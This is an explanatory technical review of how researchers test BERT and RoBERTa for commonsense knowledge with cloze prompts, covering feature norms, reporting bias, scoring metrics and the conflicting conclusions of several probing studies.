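# Testing masked language models for commonsense knowledge without fine-tuning

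## What is being tested, and with what tools?

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides of the gap. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa, which Facebook released a year later, keeps BERT's design but is trained on far more text. Because these models learn to fill gaps in their initial training, researchers can test them without further training by writing everyday facts as sentences with a blank and looking at the words the model ranks highest. These sentences are called cloze prompts, after the cloze tests that psychologists give to human readers.

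Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, gave the larger version of RoBERTa the prompt "A [MASK] has fur, is big, and has claws", where [MASK] marks the blank. The intended answer was *bear*, but the model ranked *cat* first, *bear* second and *lion* third. Much of the method consists of deciding where the right answers come from and how to score an answer like *cat*, which is wrong but not absurd.

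### How the model fills a blank

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces the token with the symbol [MASK] at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. This mixture is used because [MASK] never appears during fine-tuning, and a model trained with only [MASK] at the chosen positions would be badly prepared for ordinary text.

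Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, work through the sentence "The early bird catches the worm". With two words hidden, the model receives "The [MASK] bird catches the [MASK]". Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise

log p(early) + log p(worm),

where both probabilities depend on the damaged sentence. Nobody labels anything by hand, since the text supplies its own answers. Repeated over billions of words, this is pre-training. Models of the GPT family learn in a similar way but predict each word only from the words before it.

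Answering a cloze prompt uses the same machinery with the weights held fixed. The sentence goes in with [MASK] in place of the missing word. Each layer of the network (12 in the smaller BERT, 24 in the larger) updates a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for every position, and mixes in information from the other positions. Call the final vector at the blank h; it has 768 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. In outline, the output layer holds a vector w(v) for every word v in the vocabulary, and the product h · w(v) is that word's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

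p(v) = exp(h · w(v)) / Σ exp(h · w(u)),

with the sum running over all words u in the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary held only *cat*, *bear* and *lion*, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sorting the words by probability gives the ranked list.

Each blank holds one token, so a model cannot answer with a concept whose name its vocabulary splits into several tokens, and testers usually drop such concepts. Weir and colleagues also limited BERT's and RoBERTa's answers to about 21,000 words that both vocabularies contain, because a longer list has more words that could outrank the target.

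### What counts as commonsense

Commonsense knowledge here means generally held beliefs about everyday kinds of thing, such as that bears have fur, mountains are high and lemons are sour. It excludes encyclopedic knowledge, such as which city is the capital of the United States. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed existing definitions and found most of them lacking in substance. In its own annotation study, the two features that best separated commonsense from looked-up knowledge were whether people can get the knowledge from their own experience and whether it is only a shared belief. CommonsenseQA 2.0, a widely used benchmark, mixes the two kinds. For example, it includes the false statement "A male seahorse cannot give birth", which few people could judge from experience. Do and colleagues estimated that around half of the benchmark's questions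 call for looked-up knowledge.

Commonsense beliefs are generic, meaning that they concern a kind and not any particular member of it. They are also defeasible, meaning that exceptions do not overturn them. "Tigers are striped" is true even if a few tigers have no stripes. Such a sentence does not just mean "most tigers are striped", as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them, while "books are paperbacks" is false although most books are. *Know your exceptions* (2024) uses the wider term "defeasible generalisations", which also covers statements with an explicit quantity.

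The same is true of the properties of physical objects. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) give the examples of a rotten apple, which is not edible, and a Venus flytrap, a plant that moves. Weir and colleagues use the linguist Ellen Prince's term "stereotypic tacit assumptions" for beliefs that most people attach to a concept and speakers leave unsaid. For example, someone who says they have to walk the dog does not add that dogs need walking.

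The answer key for beliefs like these has to come from people, because logic doesn't determine it. "A bear has fur" and "a bear has a heart" are both true, and nothing in the meaning of the sentences makes "fur" the better completion.

### Feature norms

Psychologists had already collected feature norms, which are lists of the properties that people write down when an experimenter gives them a concept. Two English collections recur throughout this research.

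The McRae norms, published in 2005, cover 541 living and nonliving things. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) describes how the McRae norms were collected. About 725 participants received booklets of 20 to 24 nouns, with ten blank lines for each noun, and wrote down as many features as they could, such as what the thing looks like, what it does, and what people use it for. About 30 people responded to each noun, and the norms include only features that at least five of them listed.

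Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, ran a similar study online with 123 native speakers of British English. It covers 638 concepts, 415 of which also appear in the McRae norms. Participants listed at least five features for each concept, each time choosing a relation from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or an open option) and completing the phrase. Thirty people again responded to each concept, but the team kept any feature that at least two of them gave, so that later users could set a stricter cutoff. The team then merged different wordings of the same feature, such as "lives in the sea", "lives in the ocean" and "is marine", and split compound features, so that "has a long neck" also yields "has a neck".

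A feature's production frequency is the number of people who produced it for a given concept. For *bear*, 27 participants wrote that it has fur, 15 that it has claws and 11 that it has teeth. Production frequency measures how readily a feature comes to mind, which can differ greatly from how common the feature is. For *turtle*, for example, 23 participants mentioned the shell and only two mentioned that it has a head.

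This limits the norms' usefulness as an answer key. People name what sets a concept apart, so hardly anyone would write that a dog is larger than a pencil, though everyone could confirm it. A model may therefore be unfairly marked down for producing a true property that is missing from the list. Forbes and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators judge all 25,700 pairings of 514 objects with 50 properties. Antal and de Almeida also object that thirty responses per concept is a small number, and that menus of relations lead people to produce phrases nobody would say, such as "does make choice" for the concept "menu".

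### Reporting bias

A second difficulty is that the models learn from text whose writers leave out what readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme named this reporting bias in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. It makes how often people write about something a poor guide to how often it occurs. In roughly a trillion words of web text, *murdered* occurred about 2.8 million times and *breathed* about 0.7 million. A program that extracts general facts from text found almost a million instances of evidence that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

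Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation, to be as informative as necessary and no more, and partly to people's preference for interesting subjects. People are much more likely to mention a pencil's colour when it is blue than when it is the usual yellow. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) extends the idea from plain text to the captions people write for pictures.

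Text can imply obvious facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) likewise describes commonsense facts as ones that writers take for granted while focusing on unusual events. A model that only reproduced the frequencies of explicit statements would get such facts wrong, but one that generalised from what text implies might get them right. The evidence is mixed. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pre-trained models partly correct reporting bias and partly amplify it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large models overcome some of it for the typical colours of objects.

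### Four ways to question a model

Cloze prompts are one method among several, and the methods differ above all in what, if anything, the tester trains.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze prompt | A sentence with a blank | A ranked list of words | Nothing |
| Sentence scoring | Two or more complete sentences | A score for each sentence | Nothing |
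| Frozen probe | The model's vectors for an example | A label, such as yes or no | A small added classifier |
| Full fine-tuning | An example as text | A label, such as yes or no | The added classifier and all the model's own weights |

Testers can write cloze prompts by hand or generate them. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) describes the usual method for generating them, which starts from a knowledge base, a database of linked pairs such as *bear* and *fur* under the relation *has*. The tester uses a template to turn each entry into a sentence and blanks out the second item, and the model ranks candidates for the blank.

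Sentence scoring compares whole statements instead of asking the model to fill in a blank. With a masked language model, the tester can hide each word in turn, record the probability the model assigns to the hidden word, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. If "A bear has fur" scored −9 and "A bear has feathers" scored −14, the model would rate the first statement as more probable. Longer sentences tend to get lower totals, so the comparison is fair only if the sentences are similar in length or each total is divided by the number of words.

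Both methods are zero-shot when the model gets only the test sentence, and few-shot when a few worked examples come before it. Adding examples changes only the input, not the model's weights.

A frozen probe needs labelled data. The tester runs each example through the model and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the resulting vectors. Full fine-tuning uses the same setup but also updates the model's own weights. For a yes-or-no task on the larger BERT, the simplest classifier adds 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights. A frozen probe of this design trains only those, whereas full fine-tuning also adjusts the model's 340 million.

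Forbes and colleagues used both arrangements. They built sentences such as "An accordion is squishy" and trained a system to accept or reject them. They fine-tuned all of BERT, but for three older sources of word vectors they trained only a classifier on top. They call both procedures "finetuning", so it helps to check what a given paper means by the word.

### Reading the scores

Suppose that a model answers five cloze prompts and that the target words come out at ranks 1, 2, 2, 4 and 30.

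Accuracy at k is the share of prompts whose target is among the model's k highest-ranked words. Here it is 1/5 = 0.2 at k = 1, 3/5 = 0.6 at k = 3, and 4/5 = 0.8 at k = 10, so the same model can look poor or good depending on k.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) avoids that choice by giving partial credit. Each prompt scores 1 divided by the target's rank, so *bear* in second place scores 0.5. MRR is the average score over all prompts, which in the example is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.03) / 5 = 0.46.

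An MRR above 0.5 does not guarantee that the top answer is correct in a majority of cases, although Weir and colleagues, who rely on the metric, write that it does. If 10% of targets rank first and 90% rank second, MRR is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, but the top answer is right only 10% of the time. Because a target that does not rank first can still score up to 0.5, an MRR of m guarantees only that accuracy at 1 is at least 2m − 1. A majority of top answers is therefore certain to be correct only when MRR is above 0.75.

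Some prompts have several right answers. "Everyone knows that a bear has [MASK]" can be completed with *fur*, *claws* or *teeth*, among others. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of correct words in the ranked list down to each right answer, then averaging those shares. Suppose those three words are the only right answers and the list is *teeth, claws, eyes, ears, fur*. The correct words are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, where the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all prompts.

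Probes and fine-tuned models usually give yes-or-no judgements, and plain accuracy flatters them. In the name-based data of Forbes and colleagues, the median object has 8 of the 50 properties, so a system that always answered "no" would be right on 42 of that object's 50 questions. F1 ignores correct rejections. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that received a "yes":

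F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If ten animals in a test have fur and the system answers "yes" for eight animals, six of them correctly, precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. With more than one property, F1 can be averaged in two ways. If the same system misses both of the animals that have a mane and raises no false alarms, its F1 for that property is 0. Macro F1 weights the two properties equally and gives 0.33. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before calculating and gives 0.6, because fur is more common and so counts for more.

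### The question in dispute

Safavi and Koutra report "broad disagreement" over what pre-training alone gives a model. A model may fail a cloze prompt but judge the same fact correctly after fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the fine-tuning added that knowledge or brought out what was already there.

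## What can BERT and RoBERTa fill in correctly without further training?

Researchers ran the best-known cloze tests of BERT and RoBERTa between 2019 and 2021. The models did well at naming a concept from several of its properties, such as *bear* from fur, claws and teeth. They did much worse at naming the properties of a concept, and their results for categories ("a robin is a bird") varied widely. Both models came out in 2018 and 2019, so these scores don't show what current language models can do.

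### From properties to concept

Weir and colleagues built their prompts from the CSLB norms, using the ten properties that the most participants had listed for each concept. The first prompt for a concept contained only the most frequently listed property, and each later prompt added the next one, which made 2,660 prompts for 266 concepts. They gave every prompt to the smaller and larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa and recorded how highly each model ranked the right concept.

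With one property, the larger RoBERTa reached an MRR of 0.23. A model could get the same score by ranking 23% of the concepts first and all the others hundreds of places down, so the score doesn't support Weir and colleagues' reading that the concept is, on average, among the model's first five guesses. Scores rose steeply over the first four or five properties and more slowly after that. With all ten, the four models scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. The larger RoBERTa scored higher with four properties than any other model did with ten. The smaller RoBERTa and the larger BERT did about equally well, which suggests that RoBERTa's extra training text helped about as much as the larger BERT's extra size.

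The previous section showed that an MRR above 0.5 does not prove that most first answers are right, though the paper treats it as proof. For an MRR of m, accuracy at 1 (the share of first answers that are right) is at least 2m − 1, as shown there, and at most m. At an MRR of 0.85, between 70% and 85% of first answers are right. At 0.5 the range is 0% to 50%, which rules out a majority, and at 0.23 the share is at most 23%.

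The larger RoBERTa ranked *bear* higher as the prompt listed more of the animal's properties. Given only "has fur", it ranked *dog*, *cat* and *fox* highest. When the prompt also mentioned size and claws, *bear* came second, behind *cat*. With teeth, brown colour and life in the woods added, *bear* came first, followed by *wolf* and *cat*. According to Weir and colleagues, most of the highly ranked wrong answers fit some but not all of the properties in the prompt.

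*Buffalo* never reached the top five answers in the published prompts, even after ten clues that included horns, four legs, eating grass and living in herds. RoBERTa's first answer was *cow*, which is hardly an error because all ten clues are equally true of cows. Its second and third answers, *lion* and *bear*, are wrong because neither animal has horns. The larger BERT did worse and put *man* and *person* first. The ambiguity of the clues made a perfect score impossible, but it doesn't account for all the mistakes.

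Both larger models lost credit for ranking *phone* above its synonym *telephone*, which was the target. RoBERTa ranked *tiger* first after five clues but *cat* first after ten, one of which was that the animal is a big cat. Weir and colleagues write that a model can infer that something that flies and has rotating blades is a helicopter. In their example, the larger BERT does so, but the larger RoBERTa still ranks *plane* above *helicopter* after ten clues, including rotors, blades and a propeller.

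#### Which clues help

Weir and colleagues repeated the test with clues of only one type at a time. Functional properties (a bear eats fish) and encyclopaedic ones (bears live in forests) helped the larger RoBERTa about equally, while visual properties, such as having fur, helped less. One explanation is that a model trained only on text learns little about how things look, as earlier studies of such models had concluded. Another is that visual clues rule out fewer concepts. In the norms, the average perceptual property belongs to about six concepts and the average non-perceptual one to about three. Prompts in which each type of clue fitted equally many concepts could help distinguish between the two explanations, but Weir and colleagues did not build such prompts.

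They also swapped the ten most frequently listed properties of each concept for the ten least frequently listed. The frequent ones gave better results than a random selection, and the infrequent ones gave worse. Weir and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at capturing assumptions that fewer people find salient. Another possible explanation is that people first mention the properties that best identify a thing, which would make the infrequent ones poorer clues for anyone.

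#### Which concepts the test leaves out

The 266 concepts are 42% of the 638 in the CSLB norms. Weir and colleagues removed concepts outside the shared vocabulary, as explained earlier, and those whose names begin with a vowel sound. Their prompts start with "A", and the models follow English grammar closely enough that this rules out words that need "An". For example, they complete "A [MASK] buzzes" with *bee* but "An [MASK] buzzes" with *insect*. Concepts such as *apple* or *owl* would therefore have failed however much the models had learned about them.

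The results therefore concern things with common, short names, and a model may well know more about these than about rarer things. Some evidence on this comes from *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021), which includes nouns that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces. This was possible because the noun was in the prompt rather than the blank. BERT did slightly worse on these nouns, but the difference was statistically significant for only 4 of the 11 prompt wordings.

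### From concept to properties

In their second experiment, Weir and colleagues reversed the task and imitated the original norming study. They gave the model a concept and one of the phrases participants could choose from, as in "Everyone knows that a bear has [MASK]", and compared its ranked words with what people had written. They tested only single-word properties. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. For a prompt with one right answer, a score of 0.2 means that answer ranked fifth.

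| Phrase | Prompts | Larger BERT | Larger RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa, choosing only among words from the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 583 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| is a | 506 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| has | 564 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| has a | 537 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| made of | 495 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

For the last column, the model could choose only from words that people had used to complete the same phrase for any concept. This raises the scores only slightly, so irrelevant vocabulary was not the main obstacle.

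Some of the low scores have more to do with grammar than with knowledge. The larger BERT's 0.04 for "has" is the lowest score in the table, and its answers for *motorcycle*, which are *crashed*, *arrived* and *died*, suggest why. "A motorcycle has crashed" is grammatical but doesn't state a property of motorcycles. The same model scores 0.26 for "has a", which rules out such answers, although the two phrases also test different properties.

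The best score, 0.50 for "made of", may overstate what the model knows. Few materials are common, so a system that answered *metal*, *wood* and *plastic* for every object would be right fairly often. Weir and colleagues report no such baseline, but they do report that both BERT models predict that nearly everything is made of wood, and those models still score about a third on this phrase. RoBERTa's answers varied more with the object. For *sock*, the larger RoBERTa's first three answers were *cotton*, *wool* and *fabric*, while the smaller BERT's were *wood*, *leather* and *steel*.

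For *bear*, the larger RoBERTa's five most probable completions of "has" were *teeth* (0.36), *claws* (0.18), *eyes*, *ears* and *horns*. *Fur*, which people had listed most often, is missing. *Eyes* and *ears* are true of bears but count as wrong because people seldom list them, and *horns* is false. In other cases, the completions fit a different sense of the word. For *anchor*, the model predicted *job*, *personality* and *voice*, which apply to a television presenter.

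Weir and colleagues also tested whether the models rank correct answers in the same order as people do. For each prompt, they ranked the correct words by the model's probability and by production frequency, the number of people who wrote each word. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the larger RoBERTa, the correlation ranged from 0.11 for "is" to 0.39 for "is a", and no model came close to the human order. For *ladder*, 25 people wrote *metal* and 20 wrote *wood*, while RoBERTa gave *wood* a probability of 0.33 and *metal* 0.07. A low correlation does not show that the model is wrong about the facts, because production frequency reflects what comes to mind, not what is true.

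#### Adjectives from the McRae norms

Apidianaki and Garí Soler focused on the weakest phrase in that table. They took all 509 nouns in the McRae norms for which people had listed at least one adjective, such as *colourful* for a bouquet or *black* for a panther. They left out descriptions longer than one word, such as "white inside" for a coconut, and had 1,592 properties, about three per noun. They tried 11 wordings on the smaller and larger BERT, including "a balloon is usually [MASK]" and "most balloons are [MASK]".

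Under a lenient criterion, a noun counted as a success if any one of its adjectives was among the model's top ten predictions. With the wording that worked best for each model, the larger BERT succeeded on 287 of the 509 nouns (56.4%) and the smaller BERT on 222 (43.6%). Accuracy was very low when only the top prediction counted.

For a baseline that needs no language model, Apidianaki and Garí Soler ranked words by how often they come directly before each noun in Google's collection of web phrases. BERT beat this baseline with the better prompt wordings but did worse than it with two of the poorer ones. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that BERT has only "marginal knowledge" of the nouns' properties.

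#### All or only some

The same paper also tests whether the model can tell a property of the whole kind from a property of some members, which a list of adjectives cannot show. In an earlier project, three native speakers had chosen *no*, *few*, *some*, *most* or *all* for every pair of concept and feature in the McRae norms. Apidianaki and Garí Soler made two sets from these judgements. The first contains 788 pairs that the speakers had marked with *all*, or with *all* and *most*, such as healthy bananas. The second contains 808 pairs that hold less widely, such as red apples. They then blanked out the quantifier, as in "[MASK] apples are red".

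If BERT distinguished *all* from *some*, *all* should rank higher in the first set than in the second, and *some* should rank higher in the second. For the larger BERT, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of *all* was 0.220 in the first set and 0.221 in the second. The MRR of *some* was 0.201 in the first set and 0.166 in the second, so it ranked lower in the set where it was the correct answer.

When both *all* and *some* were among the larger BERT's ten most probable words, it gave *all* the higher probability in 55% of prompts in the first set and 67% in the second, although *some* was the better answer in the second. Only the ranking of *most* changed in the right direction, with its MRR falling from 0.235 in the first set to 0.196 in the second. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that the model's predictions largely follow how common these words are in general.

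However, the prompt can also be completed without a quantifier, as in "The apples are red." The larger BERT's first choice was *the* in 74% of prompts in the first set and 80% in the second, with an average probability of about 0.7. The combined probability of the quantifiers was often close to zero. The test shows that BERT does not produce the right quantifier when other words also fit, but it is weaker evidence about which quantifier BERT would choose if it had to pick one.

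### Assorted facts from ConceptNet

Feature norms cover only objects and their properties. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) had earlier introduced a broader test, a collection of cloze prompts called LAMA (for "language model analysis"). LAMA started much of this research. Most of it covers encyclopedic facts, but one part draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that grew out of sentences contributed by volunteers. That part has 11,458 facts under 16 relations, including what things are used for, where they are found, what they cause and what they can do. For each fact, Petroni and colleagues found a volunteer's sentence that contained both items in the fact and blanked out the second.

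The larger BERT's first answer was right for 19.2% of the facts, and the smaller BERT's for 15.6%. Four models with other designs scored between 3.6% and 6.2%. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation scored 4.8%.

Petroni and colleagues write that BERT recalls commonsense knowledge about as well as encyclopedic facts. The larger BERT scored 19.2% on ConceptNet, which is between its scores on two sets of encyclopedic facts, 10.5% on one and 32.3% on the other, much larger one. But the most-common-answer baseline already scores 22.0% on the larger encyclopedic set, so BERT's advantage over that baseline is about 10 points there, compared with about 14 points on ConceptNet.

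The larger BERT's individual answers look better than its 19.2% accuracy suggests. Petroni and colleagues print its five top-ranked words for ten randomly chosen ConceptNet prompts. The recorded answer came first only once ("Ravens can *fly*"), but it was among the five in eight cases. Several of the answers counted as wrong make true sentences. For "Birds have", BERT ranked *wings* first and the recorded answer, *feathers*, third. For "A pond is for", it ranked *swimming* above *fish*. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) raises this as a general objection to LAMA, because a blank in a commonsense sentence often has many correct fillers, and a ranking that counts only one as correct is less trustworthy.

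The data is also flawed. Apidianaki and Garí Soler inspected the 3,894 pairs in which ConceptNet records a property, the part closest to their own question, and found entries such as *divine* with *forgive* and *ten* with *10*. Some of the volunteers' sentences are also long and distracting. One prompt begins with a monkey that ate some bananas, continues with a statement that it is important to know what bananas are, and has *yellow* as its expected answer. So 19.2% is probably too low an estimate of what BERT can complete, but finding out by how much would require checking the answers by hand.

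### Naming the category

A concept's hypernym looks like the easiest thing to fill in, since encyclopedias state it outright. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested the smaller BERT on 863 words from 25 categories. The words came from a 1969 study in which people listed members of categories such as fruits or colours, so they were familiar to almost anyone.

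With the prompt "A(n) x is a [MASK]", where x is the word being tested, BERT's first answer was right for 30.3% of words. Many of the answers counted as wrong were not false, because BERT often repeated the word itself, answering *apple* for *apple*. When Hanna and Mareček excluded these repetitions, the figure rose to 38.7%. The fixed article "a" also made BERT less likely to answer *animal* or *instrument*, which need "an". The same problem led Weir and colleagues to drop concepts.

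Across all the wordings, accuracy ranged from 16.2% to 57.4%. The most accurate prompt named a second member of the same category, as in "A(n) x is a [MASK]. So is a(n) x′", again without repetitions. The second word makes clear which sense is meant, since *orange* beside *purple* has to be a colour. But the experimenters picked that word from the answer key. When a program chose a similar word instead, accuracy fell to 47.2%, which is the fairer measure of what the model can do without help.

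As with feature norms, accepting only one recorded answer per word is too strict. BERT correctly gave *felony* as the category of *embezzlement*, but the answer key did not list it. Hanna and Mareček therefore also accepted any hypernym from WordNet, a large dictionary database that arranges nouns by category, which raised the best result to 61.5%. Other answers were wrong. When a prompt asked what *mauve* is a type of, BERT offered *wine*, *coffee* and *grape*, which can be mauve or a similar color but are not categories that include it.

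BERT was also tested in an existing contest for programs that find hypernyms, with 1,500 words that included technical terms and names of individuals. It beat all the systems trained without labelled examples. The best system trained on labelled examples had an MRR of 0.361, nearly three times the 0.127 of BERT's "such as" prompt, though BERT was at a disadvantage because many accepted answers did not fit into one token.

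*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews two other studies that report different accuracies. In Ettinger's 2020 test, BERT's first answer was right about 40% of the time and its first five always included a right answer, but the test used only 18 nouns. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found 68% accuracy on 576 words with a single meaning, but they chose "a" or "an" to fit the expected answer, so "a moth is an" already hinted at *insect*. The studies differ too much in their words, prompts and scoring for a single percentage to describe BERT's knowledge of categories.

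#### A comparison with people

Cao and colleagues added a human comparison, which the percentages above lack, and tested six relations instead of one: more general terms, more specific terms, wholes, parts, opposites and synonyms. They took seven prompt templates for more general terms from Hanna and Mareček, wrote 33 more for the other relations, and applied them to about 1,260 nouns. They gave the resulting 10,507 prompts to people, four masked language models and two causal models, the type that includes the GPT family.

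Cao and colleagues' design fixes several of the faults described above. Each noun has a set of accepted answers from WordNet, averaging nine for more general terms and about three for parts. They run every template that has an article before the blank with both "a" and "an", then merge the results. To compare people with a model, they pool the participants' answers and treat the share of people who gave a word as its probability.

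People did significantly better than the models on all six relations. The parts relation ("a building has a wall") is the closest to the "has" properties in the feature norms, so the gap there suggests that incomplete answer keys and awkward articles do not fully explain BERT's low scores. The causal models were not always significantly better than the masked ones, although causal models now dominate the field.

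### Why two papers reach opposite verdicts

Weir and colleagues call the models "profoundly effective at retrieving concepts given associated properties", while Apidianaki and Garí Soler find that BERT has marginal knowledge of such properties. The papers use similar norms and overlapping models, and their data conflict much less than their conclusions do.

The main difference is whether the prompt asks for a concept or its properties. "Has fur, is big, has claws" and seven more clues leave very few candidates, and the test accepts one concept, whereas "Bears are [MASK]" leaves hundreds of sensible continuations, of which the norms may record three. The papers' results agree in the one place where their tests are nearly the same. Weir and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.08 for "is" prompts with the larger BERT, which is far from profoundly effective, and their favourable verdict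 rests on the first experiment.

The number of clues matters as much, and the high scores come from prompts that combine several. A prompt about the properties of balloons contains only one informative word, *balloons*. When prompts in the other direction also gave only one clue, a single property, even the best model's first answer was right at most 23% of the time.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested BERT but not RoBERTa. On "is" prompts, the larger RoBERTa scored 0.19, which is low but more than twice the larger BERT's score, so some of the pessimism may apply only to BERT.

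Incomplete answer keys also lower the scores for properties. To measure this effect, Apidianaki and Garí Soler had two linguistics postgraduates judge the larger BERT's top ten words for each of 90 nouns (900 words in all), including those missing from the norms.

| | First words only (90) | First ten words (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the norms | 15 | 89 |
| Both judges accept | 39 | 224 |
| First judge accepts | 57 | 426 |
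| Second judge accepts | 45 | 291 |

Judged against the norms, which record the properties people listed for each object, 17% of the model's first words are right. The figure is 43% by the stricter human standard, which requires both judges to agree, so the norms leave out more than half of the model's acceptable answers. For *mittens*, people had listed *knitted* and *colourful*, while BERT predicted colours and words such as *thick* and *short*. For *butterfly*, it gave five colours but not *colourful*.

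By the same figures, the answer key can explain only part of the failure. Only a quarter of the 900 words were accepted by both judges, and even the more generous judge accepted fewer than half. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is usually called fair. They found it hard to say whether an adjective names a property or only a passing state, as with *empty* or *destroyed* for balloons. If trained linguists disagree about what counts as a property, a model's score will depend on which judges the testers choose.

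### The effect of reporting bias

Apidianaki and Garí Soler offer another explanation, based on the training text rather than the test. Writers seldom state that bananas are yellow, but an encyclopedia does state that a banana is a fruit. The results by relation in Weir and colleagues' second experiment fit this explanation. The larger RoBERTa scored 0.46 on "is a", where the answers are mostly categories, and 0.19 on "is", where they are adjectives.

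Shwartz and Choi tested the effect of reporting bias by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with pre-trained models. They used US statistics to estimate how often various things happen to a person, from blinking to being murdered. They then compared these estimates with counts of phrases such as "person is eating" in web text, and with the models' scores for verbs in prompts such as "The person is [MASK]". They measured the distance between two sets of frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch.

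The text counts came closest to reality, with a divergence of 2.94. RoBERTa followed with 3.08, and BERT and the causal model GPT-2 both had 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on others, such as thinking and breathing. Their overall divergence was higher because they gave rare events even more weight than the text does. After "The person", BERT gave *died* and *dies* a combined probability of 22%. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT learned this from Wikipedia, which contains many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from web pages, favored newsworthy events such as arrests.

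Such prompts may not test knowledge of frequency at all. A sentence that begins "The person is" usually describes a particular person, and few such sentences continue with "breathing". BERT's answer may be a good prediction of the text rather than an estimate of how people spend their time. Shwartz and Choi accept that model scores are not frequencies, but point out that researchers often use them to measure plausibility, and the distortion matters for that use.

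Shwartz and Choi's second test of masked models concerns colours. They collected Wikipedia sentences in which one of 11 colour words describes a noun, hid the colour, and had the model fill the blank. On 10,000 test sentences, the four BERT and RoBERTa models were right between 49.0% and 56.4% of the time. Always choosing the colour that Wikipedia most often gives the noun was right 35.8% of the time, so the models had learned more than each noun's most common colour. Shwartz and Choi attribute the errors to over-generalisation, in which the models learn that a banana has some colour but confuse colours that exclude each other. In a sentence about a tasty banana, neither of the larger models ranked yellow in its top three colours.

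Further training on 1.17 million sentences of the same kind raised accuracy to between 67.8% and 70.1%. But accuracy was measured against Wikipedia text, which is also subject to reporting bias. In the training sentences, the colour most often given for bananas was green. After the extra training, both larger models were better at predicting the text but still got the colour of bananas wrong, ranking green first.

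A fairer test compares the model with people's judgements of what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) did this and found that the colours models predict without fine-tuning follow the frequencies in text more closely than they follow human perception. On average, the models amplified the bias in the text by 5.2% for objects with one typical colour and by 6.3% for objects with several. Many of the adjectives that people list for everyday objects describe how the objects look, so this bias probably also lowers BERT's scores on the McRae norms, regardless of how the prompt is worded or how complete the answer key is.

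## How much does the answer depend on how the question is put?

Changing a prompt's wording can greatly lower the same model's score. Weir and colleagues tested properties with prompts such as "Everyone knows that a bear has [MASK]". When they removed "Everyone knows that", the larger RoBERTa's mean average precision on the "has" prompts fell from 0.32 to almost zero. A likely reason is that the phrase discourages completions that describe an event, such as "A bear has escaped".

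On average across the models, removing the phrase lowered the scores for "is" by 0.05 and for "has" by 0.1, but raised those for "is a" by 0.06 and for "has a" by 0.01.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler found that plural prompts ("balloons are [MASK]") generally worked better than singular ones ("a balloon is [MASK]"). They suggest that the plural is more natural. In Google's collection of web phrases, "apples are red" occurs 919 times and "an apple is red" 278 times. The plural did better even though BERT's vocabulary splits 56% of the plural nouns into pieces and only 28% of the singular ones. Prompts with "can be" worked badly because BERT tended to complete them with past participles, which describe what someone can do to a balloon rather than what balloons are like.

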